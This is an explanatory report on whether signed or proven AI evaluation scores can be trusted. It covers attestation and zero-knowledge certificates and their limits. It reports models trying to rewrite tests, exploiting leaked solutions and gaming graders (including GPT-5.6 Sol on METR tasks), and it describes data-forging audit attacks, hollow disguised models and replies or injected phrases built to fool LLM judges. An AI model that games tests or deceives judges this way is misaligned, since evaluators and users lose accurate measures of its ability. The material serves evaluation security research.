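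The checks work best against changes to the score itself. Any edit to a signed score invalidates the signature, whether the edit was deliberate or accidental. Schnabl and colleagues say their system also prevents people from accidentally mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model.

A signature does not reveal whether somebody withheld other results. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, so an operator could block an unfavourable result before it reached the public log and then ask for another run. The auditor would notice, because it would have to upload its files again, but readers of the log would see only the better result, with a valid attestation.

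Hashes catch a swapped judge just as reliably, provided that readers know which hash to expect. But comparing hashes shows only whether two files differ. The hash would change whether an engineer repaired the test that requires the name `get_annotation` or a saboteur removed it. If the approved version was faulty from the start, its hash will still match. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the chipmaker AMD's enclave technology, says that attestation also does not show that the code is correct or does what its vendor claims.

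### When the system under test can reach the scorer

The third row of the table is a borderline case, and it matters most in agent evaluations, where the model works on a task over many steps with tools that let it run commands and edit files. If the scorer's files are on the same machine, the model may be able to change them.

Suppose an enclave loads the scoring code at 9:00 and the chip signs its hash. At 9:30 the model edits a test file, and at 10:00 the altered tests produce a perfect score. The hash and signature from 9:00 are still correct, so every check passes. But the stated scoring code did not produce the score, so the record has lost its integrity.

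Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, and it predates agent evaluations. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) describes it for small devices such as city energy sensors, where malware can run and then erase itself before the next check. The paper's proposed remedy gives the verifier trustworthy evidence of whether the device's memory has been modified.

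Many enclaves now hold a whole operating system, and they have the same weakness. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that the basic attestations in use cover only the state at launch, although these systems change as they load drivers and programs. Encrypting the enclave's memory doesn't help much either, because it keeps out the machine's operator, while a model under test is already running inside the enclave.

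One way to close the gap is to keep measuring after launch. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a Linux component that records hashes of files as programs access them, according to a configurable policy. *PS-UIE* (2026) argues that existing methods protect the operating system's core but leave ordinary programs exposed. A scoring script is usually one of those programs. *PS-UIE* aims to give outsiders verifiable evidence of the machine's current state. Even a complete log of file hashes would miss an attack that changed data in memory without touching a file.

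Evaluators can also keep the model away from the scorer by running the scorer on a separate machine that receives only the finished work, or they can restore the tests from a clean copy just before scoring. In late 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of a search for cheating in its own evaluation records. Several models had tried to change the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but none succeeded because the scoring system resets the test files before grading. If the attested code includes this reset, a reader can confirm that it took place, and the checks can then handle test tampering as an integrity problem.

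Isolating the scorer is harder when it has to run code the model wrote, as in most coding benchmarks, because that code can give the model access to the scorer. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to uncover information about the hidden tests. Schnabl and colleagues designed their sandbox to prevent such interference, but they tried it only on benchmarks that asked for text, not on an agent with tools.

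Weak isolation is common. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that earned perfect or near-perfect scores on most of eight influential agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the timing problem for any step inside the circuit, because the equations cover the calculation from its inputs to its result. But an agent's tools run outside the circuit, so if a tool returns the contents of an altered file, the contents enter the proof like any other input.

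### Leaked answers and misread answers

A leak can mislead readers even when the record is intact and the judge makes no mistake. Suppose a model saw the fix for a bug during training and reproduces it in the evaluation. The fix works, so Q(x, a) is high and the judge is right to give a high score. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from that score that the model can fix bugs nobody has fixed before.

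OpenAI found strong signs of such leaks in SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or gave exact details of the task description. Leaks can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from later versions of the software.

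Cryptography can prevent some leaks of test questions, but it cannot detect one that has already happened. Schnabl and colleagues encrypt the audit data so that the model's provider never sees the questions. If a developer commits to a model by publishing a hash of its weights before anyone writes the questions, that model cannot have trained on them.

Neither measure stops a model from finding the answers during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and notes that it can occur even when a benchmark is newer than the model. It cites a Scale AI test in which blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15 percent. The answers may also be in the test environment. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. The file was part of the environment, so a hash of the environment would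 have matched. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, stopped using SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

When an unaltered judge scores an answer wrongly, the formal argument applies directly and no check on the record helps. Such errors can be deliberate, since researchers have built answers specifically to fool judges. With the coding benchmarks, engineers could open the test file and find the line that demanded a particular function name. A learned judge has no such line, so its mistakes become visible only when someone compares its scores with independent judgments of the same answers.

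### Cheating and the evaluator's intent

NIST defines evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI does not try to establish whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. The validity of the measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent.

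This definition covers failures of both integrity and validity. A model that rewrites the tests compromises the score's integrity by changing the scoring code. If a model passes the unaltered tests without fixing the bug, the scoring code has run exactly as the evaluator wrote it, but the score is not valid. The evaluator wants the bug fixed, and the scorer can check only whether the tests pass. CAISI calls exploiting such gaps in automated scoring "grader gaming".

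CAISI's tool found few successful cases of cheating in most of its records. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 percent of attempts succeeded through leaked solutions and 0.2 percent through grader gaming. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, 0.3 percent succeeded through leaked solutions. The rate was much higher on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit a known software vulnerability. There, 4.8 percent of attempts succeeded by causing the required effect in some other way. These figures are lower bounds, and unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

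An evaluator can publish a hash of its written rules, but those rules may not match its intentions. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told models not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability. But CAISI considered it reasonable for a model to download the software's source code, as a human researcher often would, so it rewrote the rule to allow this. Publishing a hash of the old instructions would have committed CAISI to a rule it did not intend.

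CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* mainly recommends reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The integrity tools can support validity here, because reviewers can be sure that a signed transcript is the real one. After users discovered that models could find later fixes in the history of a SWE-bench project, they checked public transcripts to see which leaderboard results this had affected.

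Reading long transcripts takes a lot of time, so CAISI uses language models to search them. This search tool is also a learned judge and can make errors. It became more reliable when CAISI gave it the intended solutions and combined the verdicts of several models. People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others. CAISI also suggests that where rule-breaking is common, a language-model judge could automatically mark such attempts as failures. The final score would then depend partly on a second judge, and readers would need evidence that this judge was accurate too.

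METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the treatment of cheating. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested before. METR calculated the result in three ways:

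| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same evaluation, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. If METR had signed the transcripts and the code for each calculation, all three results would have passed verification. Readers could have used the signatures to confirm which treatment produced each number, but not to determine which number best describes the model's ability.

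Each way of scoring a cheating attempt distorts the result. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a loophole. Leaving it out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that contribute most to the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get different figures from the same model.

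METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art in software and research tasks. An attestation would have been useful for OpenAI's scores because it could have shown METR that they came from the stated model and tests.

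## Certificates that verify while the model fails

Faulty tests can make an intact score misleading, but a certificate can also mislead readers when every reference answer in the test is correct. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines certification schemes, most of them built on zero-knowledge proofs, that are meant to show that a model meets a standard of accuracy, fairness or privacy. In one of the paper's attacks, a model answered over 99 percent of the audit questions correctly, and a proof of that score would be valid, but the model answered less than 30 percent of fresh questions of the same kind correctly.

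The running example is an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants evidence that the model decides at least 95 percent of claims correctly. The company wants to keep the model secret, and it saves money whenever the model denies a claim.

The auditor chooses an audit set, here a set of claims with the correct decision for each. The company commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge that the committed model decides enough of these claims correctly. If the proof verifies, the auditor certifies the commitment. Customers can later demand proof that the certified model decided their claims, as in South and colleagues' system.

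### What a fixed audit set leaves open

Let ê be the model's error rate on the audit set, and let e be the probability that it decides a new claim wrongly. If t is the highest error rate the auditor will accept, the proof establishes that

ê ≤ t,

while customers need to know that

e ≤ t.

If the company finished its model before it knew anything about the audit set, and the set is a large random sample, ê is a good estimate of e. If the company saw the audit set first, ê can be zero whatever e is. A sound zero-knowledge proof does not prevent this, because the statement it proves is only about that audit set.

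Companies often see the audit set before their models are final. Many proposed schemes use public datasets, and Luck and colleagues write that when one company audits another's model, the auditor typically discloses the test data without checking that the model is final.

Luck and colleagues call their attack data forging. The company builds training data that teaches the model the correct decisions for the audited claims and a different behaviour, such as denial, for everything else. It then trains the model on this data in the ordinary way. An additional proof that the company followed the stated training procedure would not expose the attack, because the company did follow it and the deception is in the data. For decision trees, which sort each case through a series of simple comparisons, they prove that the trained model can decide the whole audit set correctly and still deny every claim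 that does not closely resemble an audited one.

The attack resembles data poisoning, in which an outsider slips harmful examples into a company's training data, but here the company is the attacker. It controls all the training data, and the auditor sees neither the data nor the model. Asking the company to filter out suspicious examples would achieve little, since it could ignore the request.

Other work describes simpler ways to cheat in an audit. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that replaces its model after the audit with one that agrees with the audited model only on the cases the auditor inspected. In one worked example, the new model has a fairness gap of two-thirds between two groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a provider that answers an auditor's queries online and changes some of its answers. A few well-chosen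 changes can hide unfairness. A commitment, combined with a proof for every answer, prevents both because all answers must come from one fixed model. Data forging evades this defence by building both behaviours into the same model.

### How well the attack worked

Luck and colleagues tested the attack on six standard datasets about employment, income, reoffending, credit risk, credit-card default and local crime. In each run they held back 30 percent of the data to represent real use and took 1,000 records as the audit set, or 500 for the smallest dataset. They used the rest as training data, which they altered. A single setting, from 0 to 1, controlled how much of the audit set the attacker exploited and how many training labels the attacker falsified. They trained decision trees and averaged the results over ten runs.

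On all six datasets, the attack kept accuracy high in the audit while lowering it on the held-back data. The questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy below 30 percent is much worse than that, and occurs because the forged data taught the model to give wrong answers. Luck and colleagues report that the attack also works when the provider knows only a small part of the audit set.

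A model that is wrong as often as possible would be of little use to an insurer, so another test used a model that denies as many claims as possible. On the employment data, its denial rate on the audit set stayed close to that of an honestly trained model, but on new cases it approached 100 percent. Its accuracy on new cases was still about 60 percent, because denial was the correct decision in about that share of them.

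The fairness attack targeted demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a favourable decision to members of two groups. On three datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the gap between the two groups' rates was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on new data. A gap of 1 means that the model gives the favourable decision to everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

The privacy attack targets a certificate showing that a provider trained its model with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one person's record. The noise calculation assumes that each person appears in the data once. If the provider includes someone's record several times, that person has less protection than the certificate states, even though the provider carried out the training procedure correctly. The attack requires no knowledge of audit data.

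The evidence is weaker for other kinds of model. A modified attack on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, succeeded on three datasets. For neural networks, Luck and colleagues have experiments but no proof, and they call the evidence preliminary. On the employment data, their networks averaged 88.8 percent accuracy in the audit and 69.8 percent on held-out data. That gap of 19 percentage points is substantial, but much smaller than the largest one for decision trees.

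They did not test language models. OpenAI found that three leading models could reproduce fixes from SWE-bench Verified, which shows that language models can memorize test material too. A developer might therefore be able to get a good result on a known benchmark by training on the answers, without forging anything. How far a developer could also control a language model's behaviour on all other questions remains untested.

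### Why statistical tests did not notice

An auditor might try to detect forged training data by comparing it with the audit data. Earlier researchers proposed zero-knowledge proofs of such comparisons to keep the training data secret. Luck and colleagues tried two common tests: Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares how widely values are spread.

Neither test flagged any of the forged datasets, although at the usual 5 percent significance level a test should wrongly flag about 5 percent of honest datasets by chance. The attacker built the forged data around the audit set, so it resembled the audit data more closely than honest data did. For the ages of people in one of the two outcome classes, the t-test statistic, which is near zero when two averages match, was 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data.

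An auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious. The attacker could then make the match less exact, but this would increase the risk of failing the audit.

Luck and colleagues also prove that an attacker can always pass Welch's test on every feature of the data, at any significance level. The argument extends to any test whose result depends on the proportions of different kinds of record and can't be changed much by any single record. It does not rule out that another type of test could detect the attack, though they consider this unlikely.

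### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed. Confidential-PROFITT certifies the fairness of decision trees and assumes that the provider commits to its real training data. P2NIA lets the provider supply both the audit data and the model's answers, with no cryptographic proof linking the two. The third, Confidential-DPproof, issues the privacy certificate described above. Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of the paper, also worked on Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.

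Three more schemes, all of which certify accuracy, are vulnerable if the audit uses public data. Their designers suggest using public data but do not require the provider to commit to its model before seeing the data.

The remaining three resist the attack for different reasons. In one, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test set. Both sides also deposit money, and the provider forfeits its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. FairProof uses no audit set and instead issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case. OATH keeps checking fairness on customers' queries after deployment, which provides other evidence if the provider manipulated the first audit. But all three schemes prove a property only for the data they check.

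The same reasoning applies to South and colleagues' benchmark proofs, which were not among the nine. If a provider knows the benchmark before it commits to the model, a valid proof of the score does not show how the model performs on other questions.

Luck and colleagues stress that they have not broken the cryptography, and write that their results do not show earlier constructions to be "technically incorrect". The proofs correctly establish the model's error rate on the stated audit set, but it is a mistake to assume that they also cover new data.

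*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes a certificate of how well a model generalizes. It explicitly rules out forged data by assuming that the dataset is authenticated, so the provider cannot invent or replace it. The paper describes this assumption as consistent with the literature on proofs of training. The guarantee therefore depends on who authenticates the data and how. For privacy certificates, Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a separate key, which would let the provider prove that no one's record appears twice. They leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

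### Commit first, then draw the questions

For accuracy and fairness, Luck and colleagues propose a remedy that uses existing proof systems but fixes the order of events. They call it commit-sample-prove:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh questions at random, each independently of the others, from the population of cases that the certificate should cover. It sends them to the provider with their correct answers.
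3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on these questions is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin that allows for chance.
4. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects the committed model.

By step 2 the provider can no longer change the model, so it cannot tailor the model to the questions. The audit set is then an ordinary random sample, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed error rate ê is likely to be from the true error rate e:

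Pr(|ê − e| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²).

On the right-hand side, the first e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate.

Suppose the model is bad, with a true error rate above t + 2δ. It passes only if its observed error rate is t + δ or less, which is more than δ below the true rate. The probability of this is at most 2exp(−2nδ²). The same bound applies to the probability that a good model, with a true error rate of t or less, fails, because it fails only if its observed rate is more than δ above the true one.

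With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and the bound is about 0.0007. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5 percent, it accepts any model that gets up to 7 percent of the sample wrong. A pass is then evidence that the true error rate is at most 9 percent, even if the provider is dishonest. Halving δ to 0.01 requires four times as many questions for the same confidence.

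Small benchmarks support much weaker conclusions. With 500 questions, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the same confidence requires a δ of about 0.09, so a pass shows only that the true error rate is within about 18 percentage points of the target. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so an exact calculation gives a narrower margin when errors are rare, but a few hundred questions still leave considerable uncertainty.

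The figure of 0.0007 is the largest probability that any one bad model passes. It is not the probability that a model that has passed is bad. That probability also depends on how many bad models providers submit. A provider that submitted 100 bad models, each tested on a new sample, could have a nearly 7 percent chance of getting at least one through. Readers therefore also need to know about failed attempts.

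The formal proof must also account for the auditor never seeing the model. Luck and colleagues imagine rerunning the provider from just after its commitment, with a different random sample each time. If the provider passes repeatedly with the same model, that model is very unlikely to be bad, because a bad model would rarely pass on fresh samples. If it passes with different models, it has matched two models to one commitment, which the commitment scheme makes infeasible. The probability of a false pass is the statistical bound plus the proof system's small error probability.

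The same method works for demographic parity, but the auditor has to estimate a rate for each group. The bound becomes 4exp(−2mδ²), where m is the number of people in the smaller group. A model passes if its observed gap is at most t + 2δ, and a pass supports the conclusion that the true gap is at most t + 4δ. An audit set of 10,000 people with only 300 from one group would therefore provide little evidence about fairness.

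The main practical drawback is that an audit's questions can't safely be reused, because the provider sees them during the proof and could tailor its next model to them. Luck and colleagues conclude that secure audits are unlikely to be possible with public test sets, or with reused ones if the provider learns much of their content. An auditor can collect new data for each audit, monitor the model on users' queries, or use further cryptography to hide the questions from the provider. The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' system could also hide the questions, because it decrypts the audit data where the provider cannot read it.

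The guarantee also applies only to the population the auditor samples. The theorem does not cover new kinds of customers an insurer later takes on, or claims from a region where the company operates but the auditor did not sample. Privacy certificates need a different solution because they concern the provider's training data, not its model's answers to an auditor's questions.

### When a judge supplies the labels

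Luck and colleagues treat the labels in the audit data as correct and do not consider learned judges, so the consequences for judges are an inference from their theorem, not part of it.

Suppose the auditor draws fresh questions but has no correct answers, so a judge scores the model's answers from 0 to 1. The provider proves that it ran both the committed model and the agreed judge correctly. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent scores in this range, so the observed average score is still likely to be close to the average over all questions of that kind. But this is an average of J, and the reader wants the average of Q. If E[·] stands for the average over the whole population of questions, the two are related by

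E[Q] = E[J] − E[J − Q].

The protocol limits the uncertainty about E[J]. It provides no information about the last term, the judge's average error.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the judge accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. The judge then accepts 70 percent of all answers, so the apparent error rate is 30 percent and the true rate is 40 percent. With t = 0.30, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the model almost certainly passes, and the certificate shows that the judge would reject at most 34 percent of its answers. If the auditor uses a million questions and reduces δ to 0.002, this limit falls to 30.4 percent, but the true error rate is still 40 percent. A reader who took either limit as a bound on the true error rate would be wrong.

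Fresh questions also protect only against a provider that has prepared for particular questions. A provider that knows the judge can instead prepare an answer, such as the fixed text that scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, that earns a high score on any question, fresh or not.

### A small model inside a large architecture

Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion about the model itself. Wang lists the secret use of a cheaper model among the threats that motivated NanoZK. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a proof of inference does not expose a provider that has disguised a small model as a large one from the start.

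They consider services that publish a model's architecture, such as its number of layers, but keep its weights secret behind a commitment.

A valid proof shows that weights matching the commitment make this architecture produce the given answer, but not how much computation the provider used to get it. The provider can choose weights that make much of the architecture have no effect on the answer. In the transformer design that most language models use, each step within a layer adds its result to its input, turning x into x + F(x). If the weights make F(x) zero, the input passes through unchanged. A provider can therefore place a small model inside a larger architecture, fill the remaining space with what Gong and colleagues call ghost weights, and run only the small model to answer users. If an auditor later asks for a proof, the provider can produce one for the larger architecture, because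 both models give exactly the same answer.

Gong and colleagues tested this with a small transformer and a proof procedure based on zkGPT. They doubled the model's declared depth by adding idle layers and its declared width by duplicating values, then compared the result with a real model of the declared size. The times in the table are relative to the small model's.

| Model | Declared size | Time to generate text | Time to prove |
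|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, honestly declared | 6 layers, width 512 | 1 | 1 |
| Small model in a larger architecture | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 1 | 4.81 |
| Large model, honestly declared | 12 layers, width 1,024 | 3.1 | 4.74 |

The disguised model took about a third as long as the real large model to generate text. Its proofs were the same size as the large model's, at 88.3 KB, and took slightly longer to produce. Its measured language performance was identical to the small model's because the small model produced its answers.

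The provider saves on answering users but not on proving, so the attack is worthwhile only if audits are rare, as Gong and colleagues assume. If every answer needed a proof, the saving would be negligible, because proving takes far longer than running the model.

As with data forging, the proof system works correctly, and Gong and colleagues say so, but the consequences for an evaluation differ. A forged model behaves differently in use than it did in the audit, so its score is misleading about its behaviour. A hollow model gives users the same answers it would give in an evaluation, so its score describes the service they receive. The provider's statement about the model's size is still false, as are any conclusions about cost or capability that readers draw from it.

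Some readers seem to expect proofs to establish a model's size. Gong and colleagues cite glossaries from Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, and CoinGecko, which provides cryptocurrency market data. Both describe zero-knowledge certificates for machine learning as including details of the model's size.

The attack requires secret weights, because anyone can inspect public ones. It therefore does not apply to the open-weight models for which Solberg recommends his Sable system. Of the two constructions, the one that increases the declared width also fails on transformers that use one older method of encoding word positions. Gong and colleagues knew of no company offering commercial zero-knowledge verification of language models in real time, so the attack is a warning about future services.

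The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers would have much reason to use the deception, since users often judge a model by the quality of its answers rather than its parameter count. A large exaggeration might be noticeable, and a small one might save little money. Gong and colleagues reply in part that even modest savings can matter to a provider with many users, and that companies advertise parameter counts prominently. They did not test how easily an outsider could detect the deception from a model's behaviour.

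Gong and colleagues see no complete cryptographic solution yet. A provider could prove that its weights are not all zero, but an attacker might find nonzero weights that also do no useful work. Auditors could make cheating riskier by asking unusually difficult questions, or by disabling parts of the model and checking whether its answers change. Secure hardware could show that the provider ran the whole declared architecture. Cheating would then no longer save computation, but a hollow model run in full would still be no more capable than the small model inside it.

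## Answers that win high scores from a judge without deserving them

Data forging and hollow models require a provider to build a special model, but when the judge is learned, a special answer may be enough. An adversarial input is an answer that someone built, or found by optimization, to score far above its target quality, so J(x, a) is high although Q(x, a) is low. The fixed text that scored 9.55 on MT-Bench is one example.

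### Why a learned judge has such answers

Developers train a judge on a limited set of examples, but it will return a score for any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. The replies in the training data mostly come from people or models that were trying to answer a question. Training does little to make scores match quality for other kinds of text, so some of that text will score highly by accident, and an attacker can search for it. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) explain that their own attack finds inputs that the judge handles poorly and that happen to push it towards a high score.

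Evaluators often validate a judge on ordinary answers, so its agreement with people is weak evidence of how well it scores unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) lists three changes that can give a safety judge unfamiliar examples: a new attack method, a different model under test, and different data. It notes that earlier research had not studied their combined effect.

Judges also rely on surface features that usually accompany quality, such as length. In figures that Zheng and colleagues cite, GPT-4 preferred the longer of two answers 68 percent of the time, and people did so 64 percent of the time. This preference is reasonable if longer answers tend to be more complete, but it also rewards padding. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for twelve such biases, including those towards longer answers, answers in a particular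 position and appeals to authority.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested an extreme case, in which judges received a question, the correct answer and a reply that contained only a punctuation mark, a blank space or a stock phrase for opening a solution. They should have rejected every reply. On the first of five datasets, the average acceptance rate across ten such replies was 66.2 percent for Llama-3-70B, 51.4 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 10.4 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both averaged less than 1 percent, although o1 accepted one of the replies 10.8 percent of the time on another dataset. Stock openings usually precede real solutions, which may explain part of the effect. Another reason, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, is that the judges tended to solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the reply.

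A language-model judge may also mistake part of an answer for an instruction, because it receives its instructions, the question and the answer as one sequence of tokens and has to work out where each part ends. Whoever writes the answer can exploit this by addressing the judge directly or imitating other parts of its prompt.

A reward model that only outputs a number has no written instructions to override, but it shares the other two weaknesses. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) group reward models with the models that rank search results. They count a reward model as failing if small edits can make an answer that people rejected score higher than the one people chose. They also found that retraining a model to resist one kind of edit often fails to protect it against others.

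### Short phrases that raised the score of almost any text

Raina and colleagues tested whether adding a single phrase to the end of any text could raise its score. They used two standard datasets, SummEval (100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each) and TopicalChat (60 conversations with six possible replies each). They learned the phrases on FlanT5-xl, a small judge with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries and 24 replies. They then tested the phrases on the 80 percent of passages and conversations they had set aside.

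The judge worked in two ways. In absolute scoring, it rated one text on a scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it read two texts and gave the probability that the first was better. Judges often favour a particular position, so Raina and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. If F(a, b) is the judge's probability that a is better when a comes first, the combined probability is

p(a, b) = ½ [F(a, b) + 1 − F(b, a)].

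They learned a separate phrase for each method and each quality judged. The table gives the average results for phrases of four words.

| Dataset and quality judged | Absolute score, without and with the phrase | Probability of winning a comparison, without and with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
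| TopicalChat, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| TopicalChat, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

The two scales differ, so changes in score are not directly comparable, but changes in rank are. Under absolute scoring, almost any text with a four-word phrase added ranked first among the candidates for its passage or conversation. Under pairwise comparison, the phrases improved a text's rank much less. Raina and colleagues suggest this is because a phrase has to work no matter which other text is in the comparison.

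They also tried the absolute-scoring phrases on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, judges that had not been used to find them. All three were highly susceptible when rating the continuity of a conversation. The phrases worked less well when the more powerful models rated overall quality, and results on the summaries were mixed. Even partial transfer is a problem for evaluators, because an attacker can prepare an answer on a small public model and submit it to a judge they have never queried.

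### One reply to every question

Raina and colleagues added their phrases to genuine summaries and replies, which had some quality of their own. Zheng and colleagues instead used a "null model" that gave the same reply to every question, and submitted it to three benchmarks that used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

They first used ChatGPT to write dozens of replies meant to persuade the judge, GPT-4, with self-praise or requests to be chosen. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's, these replies won less than 1 percent of the time.

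A different kind of reply succeeded by imitating the layout of the judge's own evaluation form. The judge treated part of the reply as the form and no longer compared the two real answers. A manually written version achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues then improved the reply with an automated search.

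| Benchmark | Questions | Constant reply | Best verified result of a real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The reply's ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 76.9 percent, lower than its length-adjusted rate because the adjustment favoured its short text. The best verified model's ordinary rate was 51.3 percent. The results for real models date from before October 2024.

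Zheng and colleagues assumed that the test questions were private, so they improved the reply on a public set of other questions before submitting it to the benchmarks. In a separate experiment with Llama-3 judges, they measured how much the real questions would have helped. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the length-controlled win rate was 95.4 percent without access to the test questions and 99.8 percent with access. With Llama-3-70B, the figures were 95.1 and 99.4 percent. Keeping the questions secret lowered the attacker's win rate by only about four percentage points because the reply exploits the judge and is the same for every question. For the same reason, fresh questions, which defend against data forging, don't help here.

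Agreement with people does not rule out the problem either. On a standard set of human preferences, Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority in 68.8 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent for individual people. Yet the constant reply beat the reference model in over 90 percent of the comparisons that Llama-3-70B judged. An evaluator who looked only at the agreement rates could reasonably have concluded that it was as good a judge as a typical person.

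### The same reply under each integrity check

Suppose a provider submits this system to a fully verified version of MT-Bench. The provider commits to the system, an auditor supplies new questions, and secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof covers both the answers and the judge. The company running the judge would have to support this, which commercial providers do not yet do through their ordinary interfaces. The table below shows what each check would confirm.

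| Check | What it would correctly confirm |
|---|---|
| Signature on the score | Nobody changed the 9.55 after the evaluation |
| Hashes of the judge, its prompt and the scoring code | The evaluator used the agreed judge without modification |
| Hash of the questions | The system answered the agreed questions |
| Commitment to the system | The provider did not replace it after seeing the questions |
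| Proof or attestation of the answers | The committed system produced each reply |
| Proof or attestation of the scoring | The judge gave these scores, and 9.55 is their average |
| Isolation of the scorer | The system did not alter the judge's files or memory |
| Fresh questions | The provider could not prepare for individual questions |

All eight checks pass, and none passes because of a mistake. Proving the answers would even take unusually little computation, because the provider can store the constant reply c in the file W that it commits to and prove that f(x; W) = c for every question x. This calculation is easier than running even the smallest language model.

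An answer that wins an undeserved high score still passes the isolation check, because it is only text and does not change the judge's weights or prompt. The unmodified judge scores it wrongly, so the score is intact but not valid.

Anyone who read the replies would notice the attack at once, so it is most dangerous when the evaluator publishes only the total score, as the more private forms of proof and attestation allow. Attackers can also hide the attack from someone skimming the replies by attaching their text to genuine answers. Zheng and colleagues did this with answers from GPT-3.5 and again reached win rates above 90 percent.

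### Where things stood in 2026

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of language-model judges and reviewed 45 in detail. Nine of these concern attacks, and eight target the judge itself. In one, JudgeDeceiver optimized a text to make the judge choose it over other candidates. Its average success rate was 89 to 99 percent against four open models. Texts optimized on Llama-3-8B also succeeded in 88 percent of cases against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 percent against GPT-4.

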